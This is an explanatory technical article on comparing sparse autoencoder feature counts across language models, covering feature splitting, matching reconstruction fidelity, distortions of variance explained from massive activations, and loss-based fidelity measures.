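# Matching reconstruction fidelity when comparing sparse autoencoder features across models

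## Why match fidelity before counting features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each part is one unit of the autoencoder, and most units are inactive on most text. Some units respond to Arabic script or DNA sequences, and others to safety-related content, such as the refusal of a dangerous request. Researchers count the safety-related units, and may then compare counts to see whether a new model has more of them than the model it replaces.

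Feature counts are hard to compare across models because an autoencoder never reproduces its model's activity exactly, and autoencoders capture more of the activity in some models than in others. One remedy is to compare only autoencoders that reconstruct their models' activity with equal fidelity.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an output from the vector and adds it to the vector. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. Researchers also take activations from inside a layer, such as from its neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with the residual streams of two small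 open models, Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions).

Inspecting a model's activations one at a time reveals little about what the model represents. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property that the model represents, such as "this text is in French", and each feature is commonly hypothesized to have its own direction in activation space. A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some directions overlap, and measuring one feature also picks up activity from others.

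*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case of superposition, two features in one dimension. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently, and let the network store only $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that takes the positive part of $h$ as $f_1$ and the positive part of $-h$ as $f_2$ is right unless both features are present, when $h = 0$ and both look absent. This happens with probability $p^2$, or once in 10,000 tokens when $p$ is 0.01. The decoder recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, about 99% in this example, while no linear decoder can recover more than half. So superposition works when features are rare, and recovering the features takes a nonlinear step. In a trained language model, nobody knows in advance what the features are or how many there are.

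### The autoencoder and its latents

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to estimate that list from activations alone. It takes an activation $x$ with $n$ dimensions, encodes it as a longer vector $z$ with $m$ entries, and decodes $z$ into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$z(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets many entries of $z$ to zero. In early versions it is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is called a latent and corresponds to one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in activation space. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of the active latents' directions, plus a constant. The set of directions is called the dictionary, and the number of latents, $m$, is its width. The language model that supplies the activations is called the subject model.

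Training minimises a loss with two terms, here in the general form that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give (leaving out an auxiliary term that some designs need to revive inactive latents):

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z(x))$$

The first term is squared reconstruction error. The second penalises codes with too much activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues both use the L1 norm for $S$, which is the sum of the latents' activation values. Researchers usually want to control L0, the average number of latents active on a token, but an L1 penalty controls it only indirectly. Training can also lower the penalty by shrinking the values of latents that stay active, which damages the reconstruction. TopK autoencoders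 drop the penalty and instead keep the $k$ largest entries of $z$ on each token, setting the rest to zero, so L0 is $k$. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that this makes the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity easier to compare across models.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) of any design leaves part of its input unreconstructed. This part, $x - \hat{x}$, is called the SAE residual and is distinct from the residual stream. Editing latents cannot change it, so *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) treats reconstruction fidelity as a bound on what an analysis of latents can establish.

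Much of the literature calls latents "features", but any count depends on distinguishing the two. Features belong to the subject model, while a latent is part of the autoencoder and may correspond to one feature, a fragment of one, a blend of several, or nothing the model uses. Researchers also choose how many latents an autoencoder has. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary of 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million were live. Gemma Scope is an open collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, and Shi and colleagues also cite its developers' caution that many latents probably overlap and that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

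### Feature splitting

The main obstacle to counting features is what Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it as a broad latent that approximately equals the union of several narrower ones, with almost no overlap among them. In Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 512 latents, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. Their dictionary of 4,096 had three such latents, one mostly for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode readable text, and their dictionary of 16,384 had many more. In another of the wider dictionaries, over a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. A count can therefore triple while the latents together cover the same text as before.

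Splitting a feature into several latents can lower the training loss, so finer latents in a dictionary are poor evidence of finer features in the model. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can hold six latents, one per colour and one per shape, and a blue square then activates two of them. A larger dictionary can hold nine, one per combination, and the blue square activates only one. The reconstruction is just as good and the code is sparser, so the loss is lower with nine latents even though the network has six features. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) analyses artificial data with exactly two underlying features. According to Shi and colleagues, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieves a lower combined loss on these data than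 the best two-latent dictionary, across nearly all the penalty weights tried. The 2024 paper also found splitting in a real model, GPT-2 small, where autoencoders trained on a single task spread one binary attribute over ten or more latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no clear meaning in common.

The effect of width on feature counts varies. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports the number of live latents in transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. For one language model, that number grew roughly in proportion to width between about 4,000 and 32,000 latents. *ELROND* (2026) found slower growth in an image-generating model, using autoencoders that worked on gradients for the single concept "Monster", with $k$ fixed at 32. As width rose 32-fold, from 2,048 to 65,536, the number of latents in use rose about sixfold,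 from 1,497 to 9,228. Neither result concerns safety-related latents in particular, but the difference between them is a reason not to correct every count by dividing it by width. Doing so would roughly suit the transcoders but badly overcorrect for the image model.

Some of the growth comes from finding new features. Leask and colleagues moved latents one at a time from a larger dictionary into a smaller one fitted to the same activations. Latents whose directions resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, so they carried information it had missed. The others mostly repeated information it already had, divided more finely. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises related evidence that when the width doubles, only a third of the latents in the resulting dictionary represent new concepts.

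Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic about stability in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models and found that about 70% of the latents at width 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary. Some broad latents that disappeared at middling widths came back at the largest. This is good evidence that widening a dictionary does not split every latent into narrower ones, at least in embedding models. But on their theory, a wider dictionary recovers more of the model's features, starting with the most common, so the raw count still rises with width.

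Feature splitting varies with sparsity as well as width. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured it across the Gemma Scope autoencoders and found more in the sparser ones.

### An invented case

Suppose a researcher finds 40 latents related to refusal in model A and 100 in model B. The autoencoder for A has 16,384 latents and explains 70% of the variance in the model's activations, while the one for B has 65,536 and explains 85%. These counts don't show that B has more machinery for refusing requests, because the difference could come from the autoencoders. The table gives one set of facts, unknown to the researcher, that would produce the same counts.

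| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal features the model represents | 60 | 60 |
| Features the autoencoder misses | 20 | 10 |
| Features with one latent each | 40 | 25 |
| Features split into three latents each | 0 | 25 |
| Refusal latents the researcher counts | 40 | 100 |

The two models represent the same number of refusal features. Their latent counts differ because B's autoencoder found ten more of these features than A's and split half of all the features it found into three latents each. The same counts could also arise if A represented 120 refusal features, twice as many as B, and its autoencoder left 80 of them in the residual. Dividing by dictionary width reverses the ranking, since refusal latents make up 0.24% of A's dictionary and 0.15% of B's, but these percentages are no more reliable than the raw counts.

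### The proposal

A matched comparison holds fidelity equal and then compares counts. The researcher picks a measure of fidelity $F$ and a target value $\varphi$, trains several autoencoders on each subject model at comparable layers, and selects for each model one that hits the target. With $S_A$ and $S_B$ as the selected autoencoders and $N$ as the number of latents that pass the same test for the concept, the rule is to compare

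$$N(S_A) \ \text{with}\ N(S_B) \quad \text{only if} \quad F(A, S_A) = F(B, S_B) = \varphi$$

within a stated tolerance. The reasoning is that if both autoencoders leave out the same share of their models, a difference in the counts no longer reflects one of them having captured a larger share. In the invented case the rule would forbid setting 70% against 85%. It would not by itself undo the splitting, because a wide dictionary with few active latents and a narrower one with many can reach the same fidelity and still divide concepts differently.

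The alternatives to matching fidelity hold the autoencoder's width, L0 or training compute equal and let fidelity vary. Bricken and colleagues compared two transformers using dictionaries with the same settings, which was reasonable because the transformers differed only in their random seed and in the text sampled for the dictionaries. When the models differ in size, equal width gives both dictionaries the same number of latents even if one model has more to represent. Equal L0 allows the same number of active latents per token even if one model represents more in each token. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) also calls raw L0 incomparable across widths, and it reports the percentage of the dictionary that is active as well. Equal training compute can produce a good reconstruction of one model's activations and a poor one of another's.

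Two measures of fidelity are common. Variance explained measures how closely the reconstructed activations match the originals. Loss increase measures how much worse the subject model predicts the next token when the activation is replaced with its reconstruction as the model runs, which is called splicing. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a measure of each kind for the language model Qwen3-1.7B, at widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 and at L0 values of 80 and 160. Such measures are ordinarily used, as here, to choose among autoencoders for one model. Using them to match autoencoders across two models also requires that a given value, such as 80% variance explained, mean the same thing in both.

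Matching fidelity may not make feature counts comparable, for two reasons. First, equal fidelity may be harder to reach in one model than in the other. The researcher would then have to give the harder model's autoencoder a wider dictionary or more active latents, which changes how features split and therefore the count. Second, two autoencoders can each leave a fifth of the variance unexplained but miss different things. If computation related to refusal is in the SAE's reconstruction error for one model and among the latents for the other, the count will omit it in the first model and include it in the second, even if fidelity is perfectly matched.

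## Is variance explained comparable between models?

Variance explained corrects for the overall size of a model's activations, but not for how unevenly they vary across directions. In many language models, a single direction holds more than 90% of the variance. Two autoencoders can therefore have equal scores even if one reconstructs much less of the variance in the other directions.

### What the score measures

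The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is the rest:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \text{FVU}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens. FVU is 0 for a perfect autoencoder, 1 for one that outputs the mean activation for every token, and above 1 for one whose reconstructions are worse than the mean.

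*Gemma Scope* (2024) notes that the norms (lengths) of raw activations can vary over several orders of magnitude between places in a model, so the same squared error may be negligible in one layer and severe in another. Dividing the squared error by the variance makes the score independent of scale. If every activation and its reconstruction double in length, the squared error and the variance both quadruple, and FVU stays the same.

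The division does not correct for how a model spreads its variance over directions. Take any full set of perpendicular directions, and let $w_i$ be the share of the variance along direction $i$ and $\text{FVU}_i$ the same ratio for that direction alone. Then

$$\text{FVU} = \sum_i w_i \,\text{FVU}_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

FVU is thus an average over directions, weighted by each direction's share of the subject model's variance. If a model spreads its variance evenly over 1,000 directions, each direction counts for 0.1% of the score, and an autoencoder has to reconstruct most of them to explain most of the variance. If one direction holds 97% of the variance, an autoencoder that reconstructs only that direction explains 97%.

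### Conventions that change the number

Papers compute variance explained in several ways, and the choice can move the score more than a better autoencoder would.

One difference is whether the formula subtracts the mean. If it does not, the "explained variance" is really a share of the mean squared norm. That norm equals the variance plus the squared length of the mean activation, and the larger denominator makes the score look better. The size of the effect depends on $\gamma$, the length of the mean activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations:

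$$\text{FVU}_{\text{uncentred}} = \frac{\text{FVU}}{1 + \gamma^2}$$

When $\gamma = 3$, an FVU of 0.20 becomes 0.02, and "variance explained" rises from 80% to 98% although the autoencoder has not changed. The ratio $\gamma$ varies widely between models. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) measured it at 454 combinations of model and layer, after normalising each token. It was below 1 for GPT-2 and about 15 for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

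Centring the activations before training can also change how many latents ever activate. When $\gamma$ is high, many never do, because the constant offset largely determines whether a latent fires, regardless of the input. On AlphaFold3, subtracting the mean cut the share of latents that were dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. This matters less for language models, since Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders without dead latents on every language model they tried.

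Some formulas don't count certain kinds of error. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides the variance of the error, rather than its mean square, by the variance of the activations. An autoencoder whose reconstructions were all wrong by the same vector would therefore have a perfect score. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) builds its score from the squared correlation between each dimension of the activation and the same dimension of the reconstruction. Correlation isn't affected by scale or offset, so reconstructions at half the correct size could also have a perfect score.

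Normalising each token separately changes how much weight each token gets. *ScopeSAE* (2026) rescales every activation to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across its dimensions, and its training loss divides each token's error by that token's squared norm. Averaging these ratios gives every token equal weight, whereas ordinary FVU gives the most weight to tokens whose activations lie far from the mean.

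Researchers also exclude different tokens. *Gemma Scope* excludes padding and the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text. Another option is to exclude every token whose norm exceeds some multiple of the median. The choice of multiple can change the result a great deal. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) tested an autoencoder from Qwen Scope, a public collection for Qwen models, at layer 30 of Qwen3-8B with 50 active latents. The autoencoder explained 93% of the variance with a cutoff of 20 times the median norm and 72% with a cutoff of 10 times. The stricter cutoff removed less than 1% of the tokens.

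### Massive activations

A few tokens can matter this much because of massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. They often occur at the first token of a text. Models appear to use them to create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive attention from the rest of the text largely regardless of their meaning.

A few very large activations can dominate the variance. Suppose one token in 100 has an activation 50 times as long as the others, always pointing the same way. Variance depends on squared length, so that token has 2,500 times the weight of an ordinary one, and its direction accounts for about 96% of the variance. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves a more general result for uncentred activations, that one direction must dominate when the first token's norm exceeds the others by enough. In the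 six models it examined, from the Pythia, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Bloom families, the large norms appeared at the same layers as the attention sinks.

Delisle and Tan measured what this does to FVU. They trained autoencoders on ten models: GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, two Llama 3.1 models, two Gemma 2 models, and Qwen-2.5-7B. By default, these were TopK autoencoders with 64 active latents and a width four times the dimension of the activations. The activations came from the residual stream at the middle layer, over five million tokens of Wikipedia text. In each model, the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most, accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

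Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance. Grouping all the other directions together, the weighted average becomes

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

Content FVU is Delisle and Tan's name for the FVU that remains after removing PC1 from both the activations and the errors. Their autoencoders reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, and error along it made up less than 0.3% of the total. Without that term,

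$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1}$$

They call $1/(1 - w_1)$ the dominance factor. The omitted term cannot be negative, so the right-hand side is also an upper limit on content FVU, no matter how the autoencoder distributes its errors. The table gives their results for nine of the ten models, on text held out from training.

| Subject model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content FVU ÷ total FVU |
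|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.00037 | 0.330 | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 30.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 22.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 14.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

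The Qwen-2.5-7B autoencoders explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the content variance unexplained, so they rank first in the table by total FVU and last by content FVU. Pythia-70M rises from seventh by total FVU to first by content FVU. Some pairs of models have similar total FVUs but different content FVUs. For example, Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B have total FVUs of 0.010 and 0.013, but the larger model's content FVU is almost twice the smaller one's.

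Total FVU can also change while the autoencoder stays the same. Delisle and Tan ran one publicly released autoencoder for Pythia-160M on text cut into pieces of 128 tokens and got a total FVU of 0.024. With pieces of 2,049 tokens, it was 0.119. Cutting text into longer pieces leaves fewer first tokens, and PC1's share of the variance fell from 88% to 33%. Content FVU changed little, from 0.194 to 0.178.

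Changing the subject model had the same effect in an experiment on the vision model DINOv2. Delisle and Tan gave the model an extra token, called a register, and moved the massive activations into it. PC1's share of the variance across image patches fell from 96% to 4%. The total FVU of autoencoders trained on the patches rose from 0.013 to 0.415, while content FVU rose only from 0.343 to 0.429. The altered model would seem about 30 times as hard to reconstruct if judged by total FVU.

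PC1's share also varies between layers of one model. In Pythia-160M, it is 21% at layer 1, 93% at layer 3 and 45% at layer 10. Comparing a middle layer of one model with a late layer of another can therefore cause the same distortion, even if the models are very similar.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher matches models A and B at a total FVU of 0.02, so that each autoencoder explains 98% of the variance. PC1 holds 97% of the variance in A and 70% in B. If error along PC1 is negligible in both,

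$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}(A) \approx \frac{0.02}{0.03} \approx 0.67, \qquad \text{FVU}_{\text{content}}(B) \approx \frac{0.02}{0.30} \approx 0.067$$

A's autoencoder misses two-thirds of the variance outside PC1, and B's misses one-fifteenth. If refusal features lie outside PC1, a researcher who compares the number of refusal latents would be comparing a poor reconstruction with a good one. To bring A's content FVU down to B's, the researcher would need an autoencoder for A that explains 99.8% of the variance (a total FVU of 0.002).

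This conclusion holds even if some of the error lies along PC1. If a tenth of each autoencoder's error did, the two figures would be 0.60 and 0.06, still a tenfold difference. The gap would close only if PC1 accounted for a far larger share of the error in A than in B.

### Released dictionaries

Many researchers use autoencoders that someone else has trained, and the size of the distortion differs between collections of them. Delisle and Tan compared content FVU with total FVU in several collections. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders, so total FVU was a fair guide for these. It was 1.49 for Pythia autoencoders, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen Scope. The ratio also varied within collections, reaching 1.56 at the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B in Gemma Scope.

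The low ratios come largely from preprocessing. OpenAI's autoencoders centre and normalise each token's activation, and the ratio for one GPT-2 dictionary is 1.03 in the normalised space but 10.9 in the original one. Qwen Scope removed activations with extreme norms before training but doesn't specify a cutoff. When Delisle and Tan filtered their test tokens similarly, they removed about 0.8% of tokens, and the ratios at the early and middle layers fell from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03.

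The unfiltered Qwen Scope results also show that the dominance factor can give the wrong content FVU. At layer 7, with 50 active latents, total FVU was 1.02 and content FVU was 178, so the errors outside PC1 had 178 times the variance of the activations there. The autoencoder had not learned to handle the extreme tokens. About half of its total error lay along PC1, so dividing total FVU by $1 - w_1$ would give roughly twice the true content FVU. For an autoencoder whose training data excluded extreme tokens, a researcher has to measure content FVU directly.

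### Removing the component before training

Delisle and Tan propose a repair they call bypass. It subtracts the mean from each activation, removes the part along PC1, and trains the autoencoder on the remainder. When the autoencoder runs, bypass adds the removed part and the mean back to the reconstruction, so the subject model still receives the signal it uses for attention sinks. This requires one extra number per token, PC1's coefficient.

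Bypass lowered content FVU in all nine models for which it was reported. FVU fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 0.330 to 0.218, and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the others. Part of the reason is that standard autoencoders waste latents on PC1. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least partly aligned with PC1, and most such latents do not recur when training starts from a different random seed. The extra coefficient explains little of the improvement in Qwen, since an autoencoder with 63 active latents plus the PC1 coefficient kept 99.4% of it. The same restriction kept 68% to 80% of the improvement in the three other models tested.

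Bypass improves the autoencoder but does not make total FVU comparable between models. The reconstruction still includes PC1, now copied almost exactly from the input, so total FVU still makes the reconstruction look better than it is. For Qwen-2.5-7B with bypass, the autoencoders explain 99.98% of the total variance but leave 22% of the content variance unexplained. A researcher who uses bypass therefore still has to match on content FVU.

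### Alternatives to total FVU

Leaving out the first token is the simplest remedy, but it works only in some models. Delisle and Tan found that it cut PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-1.4B the share fell only from 96% to 92%, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%. In Gemma-2-2B, leaving out the first token cut the share only from 77% to 67%, but leaving out all special tokens cut it to 15%. If a researcher drops the first token and compares Llama with Qwen, total FVU will be close to content FVU in Llama but could be about 300 times smaller than content FVU in Qwen.

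Filtering by norm catches extreme tokens wherever they occur, but it does not always equalise the models either. On Qwen-2.5-7B tokens below ten times the median norm, Delisle and Tan's standard autoencoders had a total FVU of 0.014 and a content FVU of 0.278, a ratio of about 20. For Gemma-2-2B, the ratio after the same filtering was 1.14. Filtering also discards evidence of how the autoencoder behaves on the removed tokens, which can matter if the autoencoder is later spliced into the model. An autoencoder trained on filtered GPT-2 activations did about as well as the standard one on ordinary tokens, but on all tokens its total FVU was 3.5, and splicing it in gave a cross-entropy of 5.32, against 4.11 for the standard autoencoder.

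Whitening deals with every direction at once. It rotates the centred activations onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, so that all of them have a variance of 1. In the whitened space all the weights $w_i$ are equal, and FVU becomes a plain average over directions:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{whitened}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{FVU}_i$$

Whitening discards all information about how much variance each direction holds, so a direction with a millionth of the variance counts as much as the first principal component. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) caution in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* that some of the directions may be noise. Two models could then differ in whitened FVU mainly because one has more noisy directions than the other.

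They themselves used whitening before training and computed the score after reversing it. They trained TopK and ReLU autoencoders on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. For the TopK autoencoders, whitening lowered variance explained from 0.837 to 0.794 but raised the accuracy of classifiers that use a single latent from 75% to 81%. The ReLU results were similar. So an autoencoder's variance explained can get worse while its latents get better at picking out concepts. Delisle and Tan's results for Qwen-2.5-7B suggest one reason. Whitening raised total FVU to 2.4 times the standard value but reduced content FVU by 39%.

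Cosine similarity compares the direction of each reconstruction with that of the original activation and ignores their lengths. Ignoring length is reasonable because most modern transformers normalise an activation before each layer uses it, which removes most of the information in its length. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) found that swapping directions between random pairs of tokens changed the model's output distribution 219 times as much as swapping lengths did. They used cosine similarity to decide which latents activate, rather than to grade reconstructions, but the finding supports both uses. But length sometimes matters. Their cosine-based autoencoders did worse than standard ones at detecting sentiment, and lost their advantage in the deep layers of models that use an older kind of normalisation.

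The centring problem also severely affects cosine similarity as a fidelity measure. Suppose the mean activation is three times as long as the typical deviation from it ($\gamma = 3$). A reconstruction that returns the mean for every token then has a cosine similarity of about $3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.95$ with a typical activation, although it contains no information about the text. Centring first removes this problem, but a large component that varies between tokens can still dominate the angle.

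Content FVU is the best of these measures for matching two models, because it removes the largest known distortion and keeps every token and the natural weighting of the other directions. However, it ignores errors along PC1, which can affect the subject model's predictions. Replacing PC1's coefficient with its average raised Qwen-2.5-7B's cross-entropy from 2.6 to 8.4. But PC1 seems to carry little information about a text's content in Delisle and Tan's experiments. Giving every token the average coefficient for its position left the loss almost unchanged in GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and both Gemma models, although in Qwen it still rose to 4.4. They also trained classifiers for sentiment, news topic and emotion on the full activations of eight models, and removing PC1 changed the average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. None of these tasks concerned safety, so a researcher counting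 refusal latents should check whether PC1 helps to predict refusals before leaving it out.

Content FVU can still mean different things in different models, because the variance that remains after removing one direction may not be spread equally in each. Delisle and Tan found that the 64 largest principal components after PC1 left 34% of the content variance unexplained in Pythia-70M and 74% in Pythia-6.9B. Content variance is spread over many more directions in the larger model, so the same content FVU is harder to reach there.

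## Is the increase in loss comparable between models?

The same increase in loss, say 0.1 nats, undoes more training in a strong language model than in a weak one, because each further reduction in loss takes more training compute as models improve. Many papers report a percentage score that hides this difference, because it compares the increase with the effect of removing the activation entirely.

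### Splicing step by step

Splicing takes at least two runs of the subject model over the same text. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a typical protocol, with 1,000 passages of 128 tokens that the autoencoder did not see in training. In the first run, the researcher leaves the model intact and records its cross-entropy at each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A confident correct prediction therefore scores close to zero.

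In the second run, the researcher replaces every token's activation at the chosen layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The later layers then work from the reconstructions. Attention in those layers also reads from earlier tokens, so an error at one token can also worsen predictions at later tokens.

Let $p_t$ be the intact model's probabilities for the next token at position $t$, $q_t$ the spliced model's, and $y_t$ the token that came next. The loss increase is

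$$\Delta\text{CE} = \text{CE}_{\text{spliced}} - \text{CE}_{\text{intact}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\ln\frac{p_t(y_t)}{q_t(y_t)}\right]$$

Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If the loss increases by 0.1 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 90% of the probability it gave before.

A second measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the two sets of probabilities in full:

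$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\sum_v p_t(v)\ln\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}\right]$$

ΔCE depends only on the probabilities given to the token that came next, while KL compares the probabilities of every token $v$ in the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probability for it. If the text followed the intact model's probabilities, the two measures would agree on average. On real text, ΔCE can be negative, but KL never is. Suppose the intact model gives 60% to the token that comes next and 40% to another, and splicing changes these to 80% and 20%. ΔCE is then −0.29, an improvement, while KL is 0.10. KL is zero only if splicing leaves every prediction unchanged. A researcher needs ΔCE to measure whether splicing makes the model worse at predicting text, and KL to measure whether it makes the model behave differently.

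### Loss recovered

A ΔCE of 0.1 nats is hard to judge on its own. Researchers often compare it with the damage from removing the activation's information altogether. In a third run they replace the activation with something uninformative, which is called ablation, and calculate

$$\text{Loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\Delta\text{CE}}{\text{CE}_{\text{ablated}} - \text{CE}_{\text{intact}}}$$

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) takes this measure from Bricken and colleagues and uses zero ablation, which replaces the activation with zeros. An autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and one that reconstructs activations perfectly scores 100%.

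In the residual stream, zero ablation is so destructive that almost any autoencoder scores close to 100%. It erases everything the earlier layers passed on, including which token the model is reading. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) reports an autoencoder for GPT-2 that raised the loss by 0.142 nats and recovered 98.6% of the loss added by zero ablation. Zero ablation must therefore have raised the loss by about 10 nats. Added to GPT-2's normal loss, this almost certainly made the ablated model worse than guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, which would give a loss of 10.8 nats.

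An autoencoder can score in the mid-nineties and still increase the loss substantially. One of the Pythia-160M autoencoders that Yin and colleagues tested raised the loss by 0.404 nats but scored 94.5%. For comparison, the unmodified Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B, a model about nine times as large, differ in loss by 0.76 nats on the text Delisle and Tan used.

The damage from ablation also varies between layers and between models. In *ScopeSAE*'s results for ordinary TopK autoencoders on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the layer 1 autoencoder raised the loss more than the layer 2 autoencoder (0.099 nats against 0.075) but scored higher (98.7% against 98.3%), because zeroing layer 1 did more damage. Results for the paper's own type of autoencoder imply that zero ablation raised the loss by about 7 nats in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and by less than 2 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A ΔCE of 0.1 would then score almost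 99% in the Qwen model and about 94% in the Llama model.

Mean ablation, which substitutes the average activation, is usually milder than zero ablation. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses it because a vector of zeros is far from what the later layers normally receive, which exaggerates the damage. But mean ablation doesn't put different models on a common scale either, because it can badly damage models that depend on massive activations. In Qwen-2.5-7B, replacing only PC1's coefficient with its mean more than tripled the loss.

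### Converting loss into training compute

When Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced their paper on the Alignment Forum in April 2024, Leo Gao of OpenAI questioned the zero-ablation baseline in the comments. Gao guessed that GPT-2 would recover 90% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, although it explains only a tiny fraction of what GPT-4 can do. Gao suggested that a more natural measure would be how much less compute it would take to train a model as good as the spliced one.

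Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the paper, agreed that zero ablation was a poor baseline. Nanda called it "pretty sketchy" and preferred mean ablation, especially for the residual stream. Conmy explained that they had used zero ablation mainly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work, and that mean ablation requires deciding which data to average over. Nanda added that the baseline hardly mattered for their paper because it compared two autoencoder designs on the same models, where the choice of baseline only rescales ΔCE. That reasoning does not apply to comparisons between subject models, since each model has its own baseline.

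They also had doubts about the compute measure. Nanda thought it would be hard to estimate the scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its training compute, precisely enough. Conmy objected that the measure takes a lot of compute, because it requires results from smaller language models, and that it is not comparable between parts of a model. Splicing into an attention layer changes the loss little, into an MLP layer (the other main kind of layer) more, and into the residual stream most. Gao replied that small models take little compute next to the large one and that many model series already include them. Gao also argued that any measure based on reconstruction would be hard to compare between parts of a model, because the parts carry information of different importance. Conmy then withdrew the second objection, since a researcher could rescale the compute figure as well.

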